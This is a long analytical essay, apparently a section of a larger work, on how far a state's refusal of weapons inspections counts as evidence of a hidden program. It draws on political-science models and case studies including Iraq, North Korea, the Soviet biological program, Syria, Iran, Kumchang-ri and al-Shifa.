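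Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. But nuclear material has few uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites are widely used, and their civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and count it as support for their theory because it has major verification problems. A critic might call it a counterexample, which would matter because the zone contains only five technologies. The Reagan administration opposed a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons in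 1984, arguing that many satellites could double as weapons and that the inspections needed to check them would reveal too much.

If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a refusal at an enrichment plant is more suspicious than one at a drone factory. A state with a compliant enrichment plant gives up little by admitting inspectors, so innocent states would be less likely to refuse.

### Why a strong state may attack anyway

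A government can act on a suspicion it considers improbable. Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists, argue that this explains the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their theory, a weaker state can make a costly investment in weapons that take time to develop, and a stronger state can fight a preventive war before they are ready. If the stronger state could see every such investment, war would never occur, because its threat to attack would deter the weaker state from investing. If it might miss one, the weaker state can't credibly promise not to arm in secret. War becomes more likely as the stronger state's information gets worse, and as the shift in power it fears grows relative to the cost of war.

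A simplified calculation shows the logic. If p is the probability of a program, an attack looks worthwhile when

p × (harm from the new weapons) > cost of the war

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the war, the stronger state attacks whenever p is above 5%. Suppose that p starts at 10% and innocent states often refuse inspection. A refusal might raise p to 14%, but the stronger state would have attacked anyway. Genuine cooperation would prevent the attack, because the likelihood ratio of one quarter from the earlier example would bring p below 3%. If the harm were 100 times the cost, the threshold would be 1%, and even that cooperation would not prevent an attack. Debs and Monteiro say that American leaders expected a war to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam. They compare the decision to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick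 Cheney, which held that the United States should treat some improbable dangers as certain.

They use the same reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons program. North Korea's conventional forces could do enormous damage, so a preventive war would have been far more destructive.

Coe and Vaynman object that the theory takes poor information for granted, even though the weaker state could have improved it by opening up. They cite Debs and Monteiro's view that inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no program, and answer that enough inspectors with permanent access could have satisfied the United States. Their evidence is the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that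 thorough searches could find the truth, but is weaker evidence about whether any government would have submitted to them. Coe and Vaynman largely agree on that point, since they argue that such access would have endangered the regime.

### Do governments behave like the players in these models?

All of these models assume that each side is a single actor who reasons correctly from what it knows. The political scientist David Lake argued that the Iraq war was largely a failure of reasoning. As Debs and Monteiro summarise him, Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs and did not get the best information about the cost of war, while Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational. He hoped that Russia or France would oppose an invasion and, if they failed to stop it, that heavy casualties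 would turn the American public against the war.

Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the timing is harder to defend. They say that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American leaders had less trust in their intelligence agencies to detect threats in time, and so worried more about an improbable one. A reader of their article on the blog The Duck of Minerva asked how a rational actor could treat the same probability differently before and after the attacks. A rational government might well lower its estimate of its own agencies after such a failure. But the theory doesn't specify how large that change should be, and Debs and Monteiro concede that it can't explain why the administration thought a nuclear Iraq would be so harmful. Without limits on either the change or the expected harm, the theory could justify a war on almost any level of evidence.

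The models also assume that each side knows the other's costs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the only uncertainty is whether the weaker state is secretly arming. Yet they report that the United States was largely unaware of how much danger inspections posed to Saddam's regime, and that senior officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Those officials made the same mistake as the observer who believes proof costs 0.1 when it costs 0.4. The model can explain why Iraq refused, but not how Washington interpreted the refusal, unless we add a mistake on the American side.

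A government is also made up of people with their own reasons to refuse. When Soviet political leaders reviewed their objections to missile inspections in the mid-1980s, they concluded that the military was resisting mainly to cover up bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power. The generals were hiding these problems from the Politburo as well as from the Americans. An analyst who treated the Soviet Union as one rational player would have looked instead for a military secret that mattered to the whole state.

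## Obstruction that did hide weapons programs

Iraq (until 1995), North Korea, the Soviet Union, Syria and Iran all obstructed inspectors while hiding undeclared weapons work. Their cases show how outsiders discovered the work, how long that took, and how much the obstruction contributed to the discovery. Because this section includes only states that had programs, it can't be used to estimate how often innocent states obstruct.

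### Iraq, 1991–1995

After the Gulf War, Iraq declared part of its missile and chemical weapons programs but left out its nuclear weapons and biological programs. According to the Iraq Survey Group's final report, Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of military industry, ran the concealment with Saddam's son Qusay. The army's missile command hid missiles, launchers and warheads. The Special Republican Guard, an elite force, hid uranium enrichment equipment, missile parts and technical papers, and the Special Security Organization passed on the orders. In the first months inspectors often named a site 24 hours in advance, so the Iraqis could clear it and then bring the material back.

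The nuclear program came to light first. Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate atoms by weight. The method dated from the 1940s, and few analysts knew it. Iraq's engineers disguised the main plant, at Tarmiya, by leaving out a security fence and bringing in electricity through a buried cable. Tucker recounts that American analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects they could not identify until a human source helped explain them in June 1991.

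Later that month Iraq trucked several calutrons to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. IAEA inspectors glimpsed the load, but the Iraqis kept them out of the barracks until the trucks had gone. American satellites traced the trucks to a military transport base at Fallujah. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were leaving, gave chase, and photographed the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The refusal to open the barracks was weak evidence on its own, but the satellite tracking and the photographs linked it to equipment for enriching uranium.

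In September 1991 another IAEA team searched a centre in Baghdad and found documents and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. Soldiers held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days and told them to leave the papers behind, then gave in. The inspectors learned little from the standoff about whether Iraq had worked on a bomb, because they already had papers showing that it had.

Iraq's biological program stayed hidden for much longer, although inspectors knew of its main factory, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraqi officials said the plant made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, and the products they presented as proof were professionally made, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Many UNSCOM inspectors concluded that nobody could have produced biological weapons there, because the plant had so little to protect its workers from contamination. Iraq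 later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at the site.

Technical details and sales records contradicted Iraq's cover story. A drier at Al Hakam made particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to inhale. Western suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had bought nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to cultivate bacteria, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics, which had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. Hospitals buy growth media in small packages because the media spoil soon after opening, whereas Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its evidence in early 1995, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring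 in Iraq*. On 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

Tucker records no major standoff between the summer of 1992 and March 1996. On 20 June 1995, UNSCOM reported that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not fit a pattern of concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Duelfer later explained in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that the report had skipped over some of his colleagues' doubts because support for inspections was weakening in the Security Council. In February 1995, a credible defector had told UNSCOM that Iraq still kept material in every prohibited area.

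Kamil fled to Jordan seven weeks after the report. Iraq then admitted that its declarations had been wrong in all areas, and that it had bought missile parts and tested missiles without UNSCOM's monitors noticing. An analyst who judged Iraq by how often it turned inspectors away would have viewed it most favorably in the years when its concealment was working well.

Iraq staged even the disclosures that followed. Since 1991 its security services had moved the programs' technical papers between safe houses and some nuclear documents around in a railway car. The Iraq Survey Group found that after Kamil fled, a Special Republican Guard crew spent nearly two days burning the papers, destroying about a quarter of them before new orders came. The crew then trucked the rest by night to Kamil's chicken farm, apparently so that he would take the blame. The Independent reported that officials diverted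 Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, to the farm on 20 August as he was about to leave the country. Inspectors saw pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

The contents were genuine. The IAEA described more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes containing papers on every category of weapon. It also reported a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, though Iraq had never diverted any of the fuel. By October Iraq had revealed that it had deployed bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents before the Gulf War, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. UNSCOM told the Security Council that without Iraq's admissions it would have needed long periods of further inspection and inquiries abroad (United Nations, 1995).

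Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons in 1991, so much of what it was still hiding in 1995 was the record of past work. The papers still confirmed UNSCOM's suspicions. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's highest leaders had directed the deception and began searching for documents at sites associated with them, which led to the disputes of 1996 and 1998.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

In North Korea, inspectors had physical evidence of a false declaration before they met a serious refusal. The country's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992. The next month, North Korea declared having separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, in a single operation in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio between the two shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. Dust that inspectors wiped from equipment at the Yongbyon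 nuclear centre pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

Testing more waste might have settled the question. American satellite pictures showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores. North Korea seemed to have disguised them with earth and trees, and said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear program. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which can cover sites a state has not declared, and its Board of Governors gave North Korea a month to agree. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

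This refusal was much more informative than Iraq's at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors had measured a discrepancy and had asked for the test most likely to resolve it. If the declaration was accurate, samples from the two sites would probably have helped North Korea. North Korea could have refused in order to protect real military secrets there, but the americium would still have needed another explanation.

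Still, the refusal did not show how large the deception was. The dust showed when North Korea had separated plutonium but not how much, and estimates ranged from a few grams more than it had declared to enough for one or two bombs. North Korea never granted the special inspection, and in 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that ruined another means of reconstructing the reactor's history. The samples had exposed the false declaration within a year, but North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006.

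### The Soviet biological program

Germs leave fewer lasting traces than plutonium, so outsiders who suspected the Soviet Union of making biological weapons relied heavily on people who had worked on the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there but for years could not prove it.

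In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. Britain and the United States then pressed for access, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four institutes. The hosts used up hours on meals and speeches, kept the visitors out of some laboratories and denied that anyone was working on weapons. The team still saw test chambers and production capacity that seemed excessive for civilian research. At the Koltsovo institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on the smallpox virus, but senior staff then denied it.

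Without Pasechnik, the visits might have established little. An institute that handles dangerous germs has good safety reasons to keep strangers out of its laboratories, and large fermenters can make vaccines. The visitors knew from his account which institutes to choose and what the equipment was probably for.

Russia made its admissions after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992, 13 years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin said that military work had caused it, and Russia declared the same year that the offensive program had continued until March 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, emigrated to the United States that autumn and described a bigger program than officials had acknowledged. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind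 of the military laboratory. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders have not been able to confirm how completely the work ended.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Satellite pictures described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) show that Syria had cleared and levelled the site on a large scale by the end of October. It later put up new buildings there. The United States had concluded that the destroyed building was a nuclear reactor, but according to the Arms Control Association, it gave its information to the IAEA only nearly eight months after the attack.

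Syria gave inspectors only partial access. The IAEA (2008) asked on 2 May 2008 to visit Dair Alzour and three other locations, and its inspectors reached the levelled Dair Alzour site on 23 June. But Syria withheld documents about the building and denied access to the debris and salvaged equipment. It also refused a second visit and kept inspectors away from the three other locations, which were military sites whose appearance had changed, according to Arab News' *Syrian nuclear activity at bombed site suspected*.

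Some of this conduct had a plausible innocent explanation. After an air raid, a government might well clear away the ruins, and might refuse to show military sites to an agency whose members included the attacker's allies. The samples were harder to explain because they contained many particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) rated that explanation improbable.

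In 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. He said Syria had not cooperated fully but his agency had enough information without it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In June, less than four years after the bombing, the Board of Governors declared Syria in breach of its obligations. In its resolution, the Board treated Syria's refusal to engage as a matter of serious concern, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, but the conclusion about the building rested on samples, imagery and other information.

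Syria's obstruction hid other parts of the program for another 15 years. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access in 2025. Samples from 2024 had already shown processed uranium at one of three locations connected with Dair Alzour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). In a letter of 17 July 2026, the government told the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors who went there in August found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it.

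Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. According to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that only the loading of fuel had remained, and he did not rule out that Syria had set off explosions to obstruct an investigation. On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its 2011 finding of non-compliance.

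The new evidence, tonnes of fuel rods, is far harder to explain away than particles in soil, and it shows that Syria had a supply of fuel as well as a building. The IAEA's report still called the bombed building "very likely" a reactor, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Grossi said that the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged". It is therefore still an inference that Assad wanted a bomb, though the secrecy, the design and the hidden fuel strongly support it.

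### Iran up to June 2025

Iran also removed buildings and soil, but its case is harder to interpret because most of the work it was hiding had stopped long before inspectors reached a conclusion.

Satellite pictures showed that Iran demolished the buildings at Lavizan-Shian, a research site in Tehran with links to the military, and scraped away the ground between the summer of 2003 and the spring of 2004. Iran said it was returning the land to the city. IAEA inspectors took samples there in June 2004 and found no nuclear material, but the agency warned that the demolition would have made any traces very difficult to detect. The search was therefore inconclusive, as it had been at Iraq's Agriculture Ministry.

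The dispute over Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, lasted longer. Inspectors visited parts of it in 2005 and found nothing unusual. Later the IAEA received information that Iran had installed a steel chamber in one building for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Early in 2012 it asked to see that building, and Iran refused. Over the following months satellite pictures showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, moving earth and altering the building. Amano did not get inside until September 2015, and by then the room was empty. Samples contained two particles of processed uranium, which the IAEA thought too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there.

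Iran's refusal of access at Parchin was more suspicious than an ordinary refusal at a military base, because the inspectors had asked about one building and Iran then altered it. In its December 2015 assessment, the IAEA said that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building and that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. It did not treat the earth-moving as proof of an explosives chamber.

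In the same assessment, the IAEA used documents, imagery, interviews and intelligence from member states to conclude more broadly that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that this work had not gone beyond studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and it had no credible sign of such work after 2009. Amano had told the Board in June 2011, in a statement reprinted by eNews Park Forest, that Iran's lack of cooperation left the IAEA unable to give credible assurance that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. This was a more careful claim than saying that the lack of cooperation showed that such material existed.

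In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, stored nuclear equipment and material. Satellite pictures showed that Iran had been removing containers from the site. Iran dismissed the accusation, but IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to their satisfaction.

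The particles mattered because inspectors had collected the dust at Turquzabad themselves, and a forger could not easily have planted it there. Iran had long called the intelligence against it forged, and an analyst could reasonably have discounted much of it because it came from Israel, a declared enemy.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavizan-Shian, Turquzabad and other undeclared sites were part of a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, and that parts of the program had used undeclared nuclear material. It judged that in 2003 Iran had used uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian to make explosively driven neutron sources, which are used to start the chain reaction in a bomb. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Al-Monitor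 (2026) reported that by September 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

Observers who read Iran's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons work were right about the past. But in 2025, more than 20 years after the demolition at Lavizan-Shian, the IAEA said it had no credible indication that Iran was still running the same program. Observers who took the obstruction of 2012 to 2025 as proof that it was went further than the agency did. Iran's uranium enrichment was a separate worry, and inspectors learned much of what they knew about it from sites they could visit.

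### What the obstruction contributed

Obstruction did not prove the program by itself in any of these cases. Usually it could not have started the inquiry either, because inspectors asked for access to a particular place only after something else had made them suspect it. A human source explained the calutrons, dust showed that North Korea's declaration was false, Pasechnik pointed to the Soviet institutes, and American intelligence identified the Syrian reactor. The refusals came later. Tucker similarly concludes from Iraq that a right to go anywhere at any time is useful only to inspectors who know where to go.

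Obstruction is only a partial guide to where inspectors should look. Being refused entry rarely taught them much about a place they had already asked to enter, and they learned more from false statements and from concealment in progress. Iraq's story about the burned clinics gave UNSCOM figures to compare with hospital consumption, and the trucks leaving Abu Ghraib led inspectors to the calutrons. At Parchin, the earth-moving showed that Iran cared about the building inspectors had asked to see, but it also destroyed evidence.

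Physical evidence can raise the probability of a program much more than a refusal does, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. With a prior of 10% and the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example of high baseline secrecy, a refusal raises the probability only to 14%. Suppose inspectors also find dust that is 20 times as likely to be present if a program exists as if none does. The dust alone would raise the probability to 69%, and the dust and the refusal together would raise it to 77%, provided that the two are independent.

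That assumption can understate how strongly a refusal counts as evidence. Once North Korea knew the results of the dust analysis, it had more reason to allow another test if its declaration was true, and more reason to prevent one if it was false. The likelihood ratio of a refusal at that point was probably well above 1.5. The same refusal in April 1992, before anyone had taken a sample, would have been much weaker evidence.

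Tucker judged that Iraq's early intimidation made the inspectors more determined and pushed them towards surprise visits, aerial photography and seizing documents. The inspectors also stopped telling Iraq everything they knew, because Iraqi officials had been adjusting their declarations to match what they were told. These tactics were possible only because the Security Council was united at the time and could threaten force. Syria faced no comparable pressure after 2011 and gave up very little until its government fell.

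How a program was exposed depended partly on what the state was hiding. Invisible traces of uranium and plutonium survived bulldozing and fresh earth, so levelling Dair Alzour and emptying Turquzabad did not remove all the evidence. Biological programs were easier to pass off as ordinary research or industry, and exposing them took suppliers' records, defectors or a new government. Even for nuclear programs, samples seldom revealed the full size of the effort. Iraq's papers came to light because Kamil had fled, and Syria's fuel was revealed because Assad had fled.

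## Suspected sites that held nothing, and what the case record can measure

In August 1998 American officials were making accusations about an unfinished tunnel complex in North Korea and a medicine factory in Sudan. The United States destroyed the factory with missiles, and American experts eventually searched the tunnels. Nobody has since shown that either site held what the officials suspected.

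### Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. American intelligence agencies then looked for secret work elsewhere and came to suspect Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon, where labourers were tunnelling into a mountain. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there too. The amount of soil removed suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of a high-voltage fence and a large military force around the area.

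The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was certain that the site was a secret nuclear plant. The CIA was more sceptical. According to one senior official cited in a CNN article (2013), there were innocent explanations for virtually everything the DIA pointed to. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, attributes the DIA's confidence partly to a belief it already held. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, he notes that the DIA's director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever agreements it signed. Froscher warns that people who are sure that secret work is under way somewhere are likely to see it even where there is none.

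Underground construction was weak evidence of a prohibited program in North Korea. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones (1998) drew on thirteen trips there, most of them as an American diplomat. He explained that the army remembered American bombing in the Korean War and had put most military installations and many factories underground. Yet he also wrote that if North Korea did not allow a visit, it would be "time to become concerned". He didn't allow for the same baseline secrecy when judging a refusal, although an army that digs to escape American bombs has an obvious reason to keep American experts from measuring its tunnels.

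In November 1998, North Korea refused access to a tunnel suspected of holding a reactor unless the United States paid up to $300 million. The American envoy, Charles Kartman, spoke of "compelling evidence" of nuclear work, and the Los Angeles Times editorial *N. Korea's Self-Destructiveness* (1998) called the refusal a show of bad faith. But the terms may have suggested that there was no reactor. The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'* reported that North Korea wanted the money if the suspicions turned out to be unfounded. A government with a reactor in the tunnel would have earned nothing on those terms, unless it could clear the site first. CBS News instead described the demand as a fee for the right to look, which would be much weaker evidence, because a poor country might charge it whether or not it had a reactor.

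By mid-December North Korea had dropped the demand and accepted a visit in principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*. In March 1999 it agreed to a first visit in May and further visits later. In return, the United States promised to help it grow more potatoes, according to the association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. American officials denied that food aid was part of the deal, but Froscher writes that North Korea admitted the inspectors in exchange for 400,000 tons of it.

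Fourteen Americans spent two days criss-crossing the tunnels at their own pace, measuring and filming every underground area, according to a State Department report reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plant to separate plutonium, though North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second team found the site empty and unchanged in May 2000 (State Department, 2000).

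Sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit. A critic quoted by AP (1999) said North Korea had almost a year to "clean out" the tunnels. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would be there. If so, the tunnels would have been empty whether or not North Korea was planning a reactor. Their size and layout are better evidence, because they are much harder to alter than equipment is to remove.

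Outsiders still don't know what the tunnels were for. A defector's account connected them to a uranium mill about 30 kilometres away, but the account reached the public through a Korean translation of a Chinese report, and neither visit supported it. Gary Samore, who had urged the White House to take the DIA's warning seriously, later called doing so the biggest mistake of his civil service career.

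### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier, and American officials linked the plant to the group's leader, Osama bin Laden. Their main evidence against the plant was a soil sample taken beside it, which they said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

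Secrecy and guards were supporting evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Targets Shared Insidious Links, U.S. Intelligence Officials Say* described a drug company with no apparent product, no customers and a fence manned by soldiers. An official statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute placed the target inside a "secured chemical plant". The soldiers would have been weak evidence even if the description was right, because Sudan was fighting a civil war and had ordinary reasons to guard its industry.

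The description did not hold up well. Kroll Associates, an investigations firm working for the plant's owner, Salah Idris, found no secret activity and no more security than at any chemical plant, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). The finding needs some caution because Idris was Kroll's client and the outlet opposed the strike. But the American government's account also changed. By September the Pentagon said it assumed that many chemical weapons plants were, or looked like, dual-use factories. Under that assumption, finding medicines at the plant would not have reduced suspicion, even though their absence had been treated as suspicious in August.

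In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. In *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, White House aides Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent Clinton's national security adviser a draft reply defending the strike. The pages released since then don't mention the guards or the missing customers. They list a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs, which the plant never delivered, among the plant's ties to Iraq.

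The draft reply also shows how much depended on the soil sample. It cited the agencies' judgment that al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw chemical weapons work, but the agencies had inferred that connection partly from the sample. If the sample justified multiplying the odds of a weapons plant by 5, an analyst who counted the connection as separate, equally strong evidence would multiply them by 25 with hardly any new information.

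Outsiders could not check the soil sample. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that officials released little about it beyond the dates of collection and analysis. Michael Barletta, a weapons researcher cited in *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, pointed out that EMPTA near the boundary might have come from storage or transport nearby rather than from production in the plant. The United States rejected Sudan's request for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil, according to Human Rights Watch. Sudan's request was mild evidence of innocence, though inviting inspectors to a ruin carried less risk than inviting them to a working factory. The United States may have been protecting intelligence sources or hiding a weak case.

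There may have been better grounds for suspecting Sudan than for suspecting the al-Shifa plant. UN inspectors thought Iraq might have moved some chemical weapons work to Sudan, but the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that they were interested in a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. The New York Review of Books found that later testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, partly supported the claim of chemical weapons work in the city. Neither report shows that al-Shifa made weapons, but the plant's status remains unproven, so it would be wrong to count it as a confirmed false alarm.

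### Soviet and Russian visitors to American sites

Observers can also raise a false alarm when their hosts cooperate. In December 1991, a Soviet delegation toured American sites with a past or present role in biological research, in return for the Western visit to Soviet institutes that January. The sites included Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where the army had once made biological weapons. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969.

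Ken Alibek, then deputy head of the Soviet network Biopreparat, was one of the visitors. In his memoir, Biohazard, he describes an officer who insisted on climbing a suspicious structure that turned out to be a water tower. Alibek came home convinced that the Americans had no offensive program, but by his account military members of the delegation reported signs of one. They had a motive to report them, because an American program would have justified their own.

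Russian teams visited American civilian sites in 1994 under an agreement with the United States and Britain. One was a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The army had built it during the Second World War to produce anthrax, and Pfizer had since used it to make antibiotics. Russian officials took its remaining wartime features as signs of a reserve capacity for weapons, but old buildings and fermenters could not show what anyone intended to do with them.

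### Which cases reach the record

A researcher would need to count four kinds of case to measure how often refusal misleads. The table gives an example of each and the reason many others go unrecorded.

| | Prohibited program | No prohibited program |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspectors | North Korea's waste sites, 1993. Proof may take decades. | Kumchang-ri, 1998, counting only that site. Often nobody presses for entry, so nobody learns the truth. |
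| Cooperates, at least in appearance | Iraq before 1991. The program goes uncounted for as long as it stays hidden. | The American sites, 1991. Such cases are probably common but attract little study. |

The United States learned that Kumchang-ri was empty only because it bargained for months and then sent a team. If it had given up in November 1998, the site might still be on lists of probable nuclear plants. Many innocent refusals must never be shown to be innocent, particularly where the suspicion was too weak to justify a long dispute.

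Programs behind apparent cooperation are even harder to count. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared sites. The program was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Froscher recalls that its scale stunned the agency, which had not traditionally looked for secret sites. The CIA made a similar mistake about North Korea in 1986, when it read the country's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign of peaceful intent. In 1992 North Korea offered inspectors a standing invitation to visit any site, so a researcher who stopped counting that summer would have classed it as cooperative.

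These gaps can badly distort an estimate. Take the earlier example of 100 states with high baseline secrecy, in which 27 of 30 guilty states and 42 of 70 innocent ones refuse. Only 39% of the refusing states are guilty, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Now suppose that researchers learn the truth about these states:

- 18 of the 27 guilty states that refuse, but only 6 of the 42 innocent ones
- 1 of the 3 guilty states that cooperate, and 21 of the 28 innocent ones

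In their records, 18 of the 24 refusing states (75%) are guilty. The likelihood ratio appears to be 18/19 divided by 6/27, or about 4.3. Both figures greatly overstate how incriminating refusal is.

Resolved cases can also understate the share of refusals that come from guilty states. If researchers expose only 9 of the 27 guilty states because the others keep inspectors out, while 28 of the 42 innocent states eventually relent and clear themselves, guilty states account for only 24% of the resolved refusals. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the real record.

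Researchers also have to decide what counts as a case. Kumchang-ri had no reactor, but by the late 1990s American agencies had information that North Korea was obtaining technology from Pakistan to enrich uranium. North Korea's refusal of access therefore wrongly suggested a reactor in the tunnels, but it may have correctly suggested that the government was pursuing a prohibited program. The classification also depends on the date researchers choose, because North Korea refused access in November and accepted it in principle in December.

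Even without these problems, the known cases would be too few. There are seven, counting the five earlier cases in which obstruction hid a program and two, Kumchang-ri and Iraq in 2003, in which the suspected program did not exist. If these were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of refusals that are innocent would run from about 4% to 71%. Even a precise figure would not be enough to calculate the likelihood ratio, which also requires knowing how many innocent and guilty states cooperated.

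### What the cases can establish

Every cell of the table contains at least one example, and one example is enough to disprove a universal claim. A government can refuse access to a site that holds nothing prohibited, and it can admit inspectors while running a secret program somewhere else.

The cases also allow rough comparisons between kinds of refusal. North Korea's refusals in 1993 and 1998 are useful to compare because the government and its habits of secrecy were much the same both times. In 1993 it refused a test that could have resolved a measured discrepancy in its plutonium declaration, and it never relented. In 1998 the Americans had pictures of digging, and North Korea demanded compensation, lowered its demand and let them in within seven months.

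A refusal that persists after a measured discrepancy therefore seems more incriminating than one open to bargaining. The comparison is imperfect, since the visitors in 1998 were Americans who could offer aid and those in 1993 were international inspectors. It also doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for either refusal. Guards at a fence, as at al-Shifa, are weaker evidence than either refusal, because a government may post them without having turned any inspector away.

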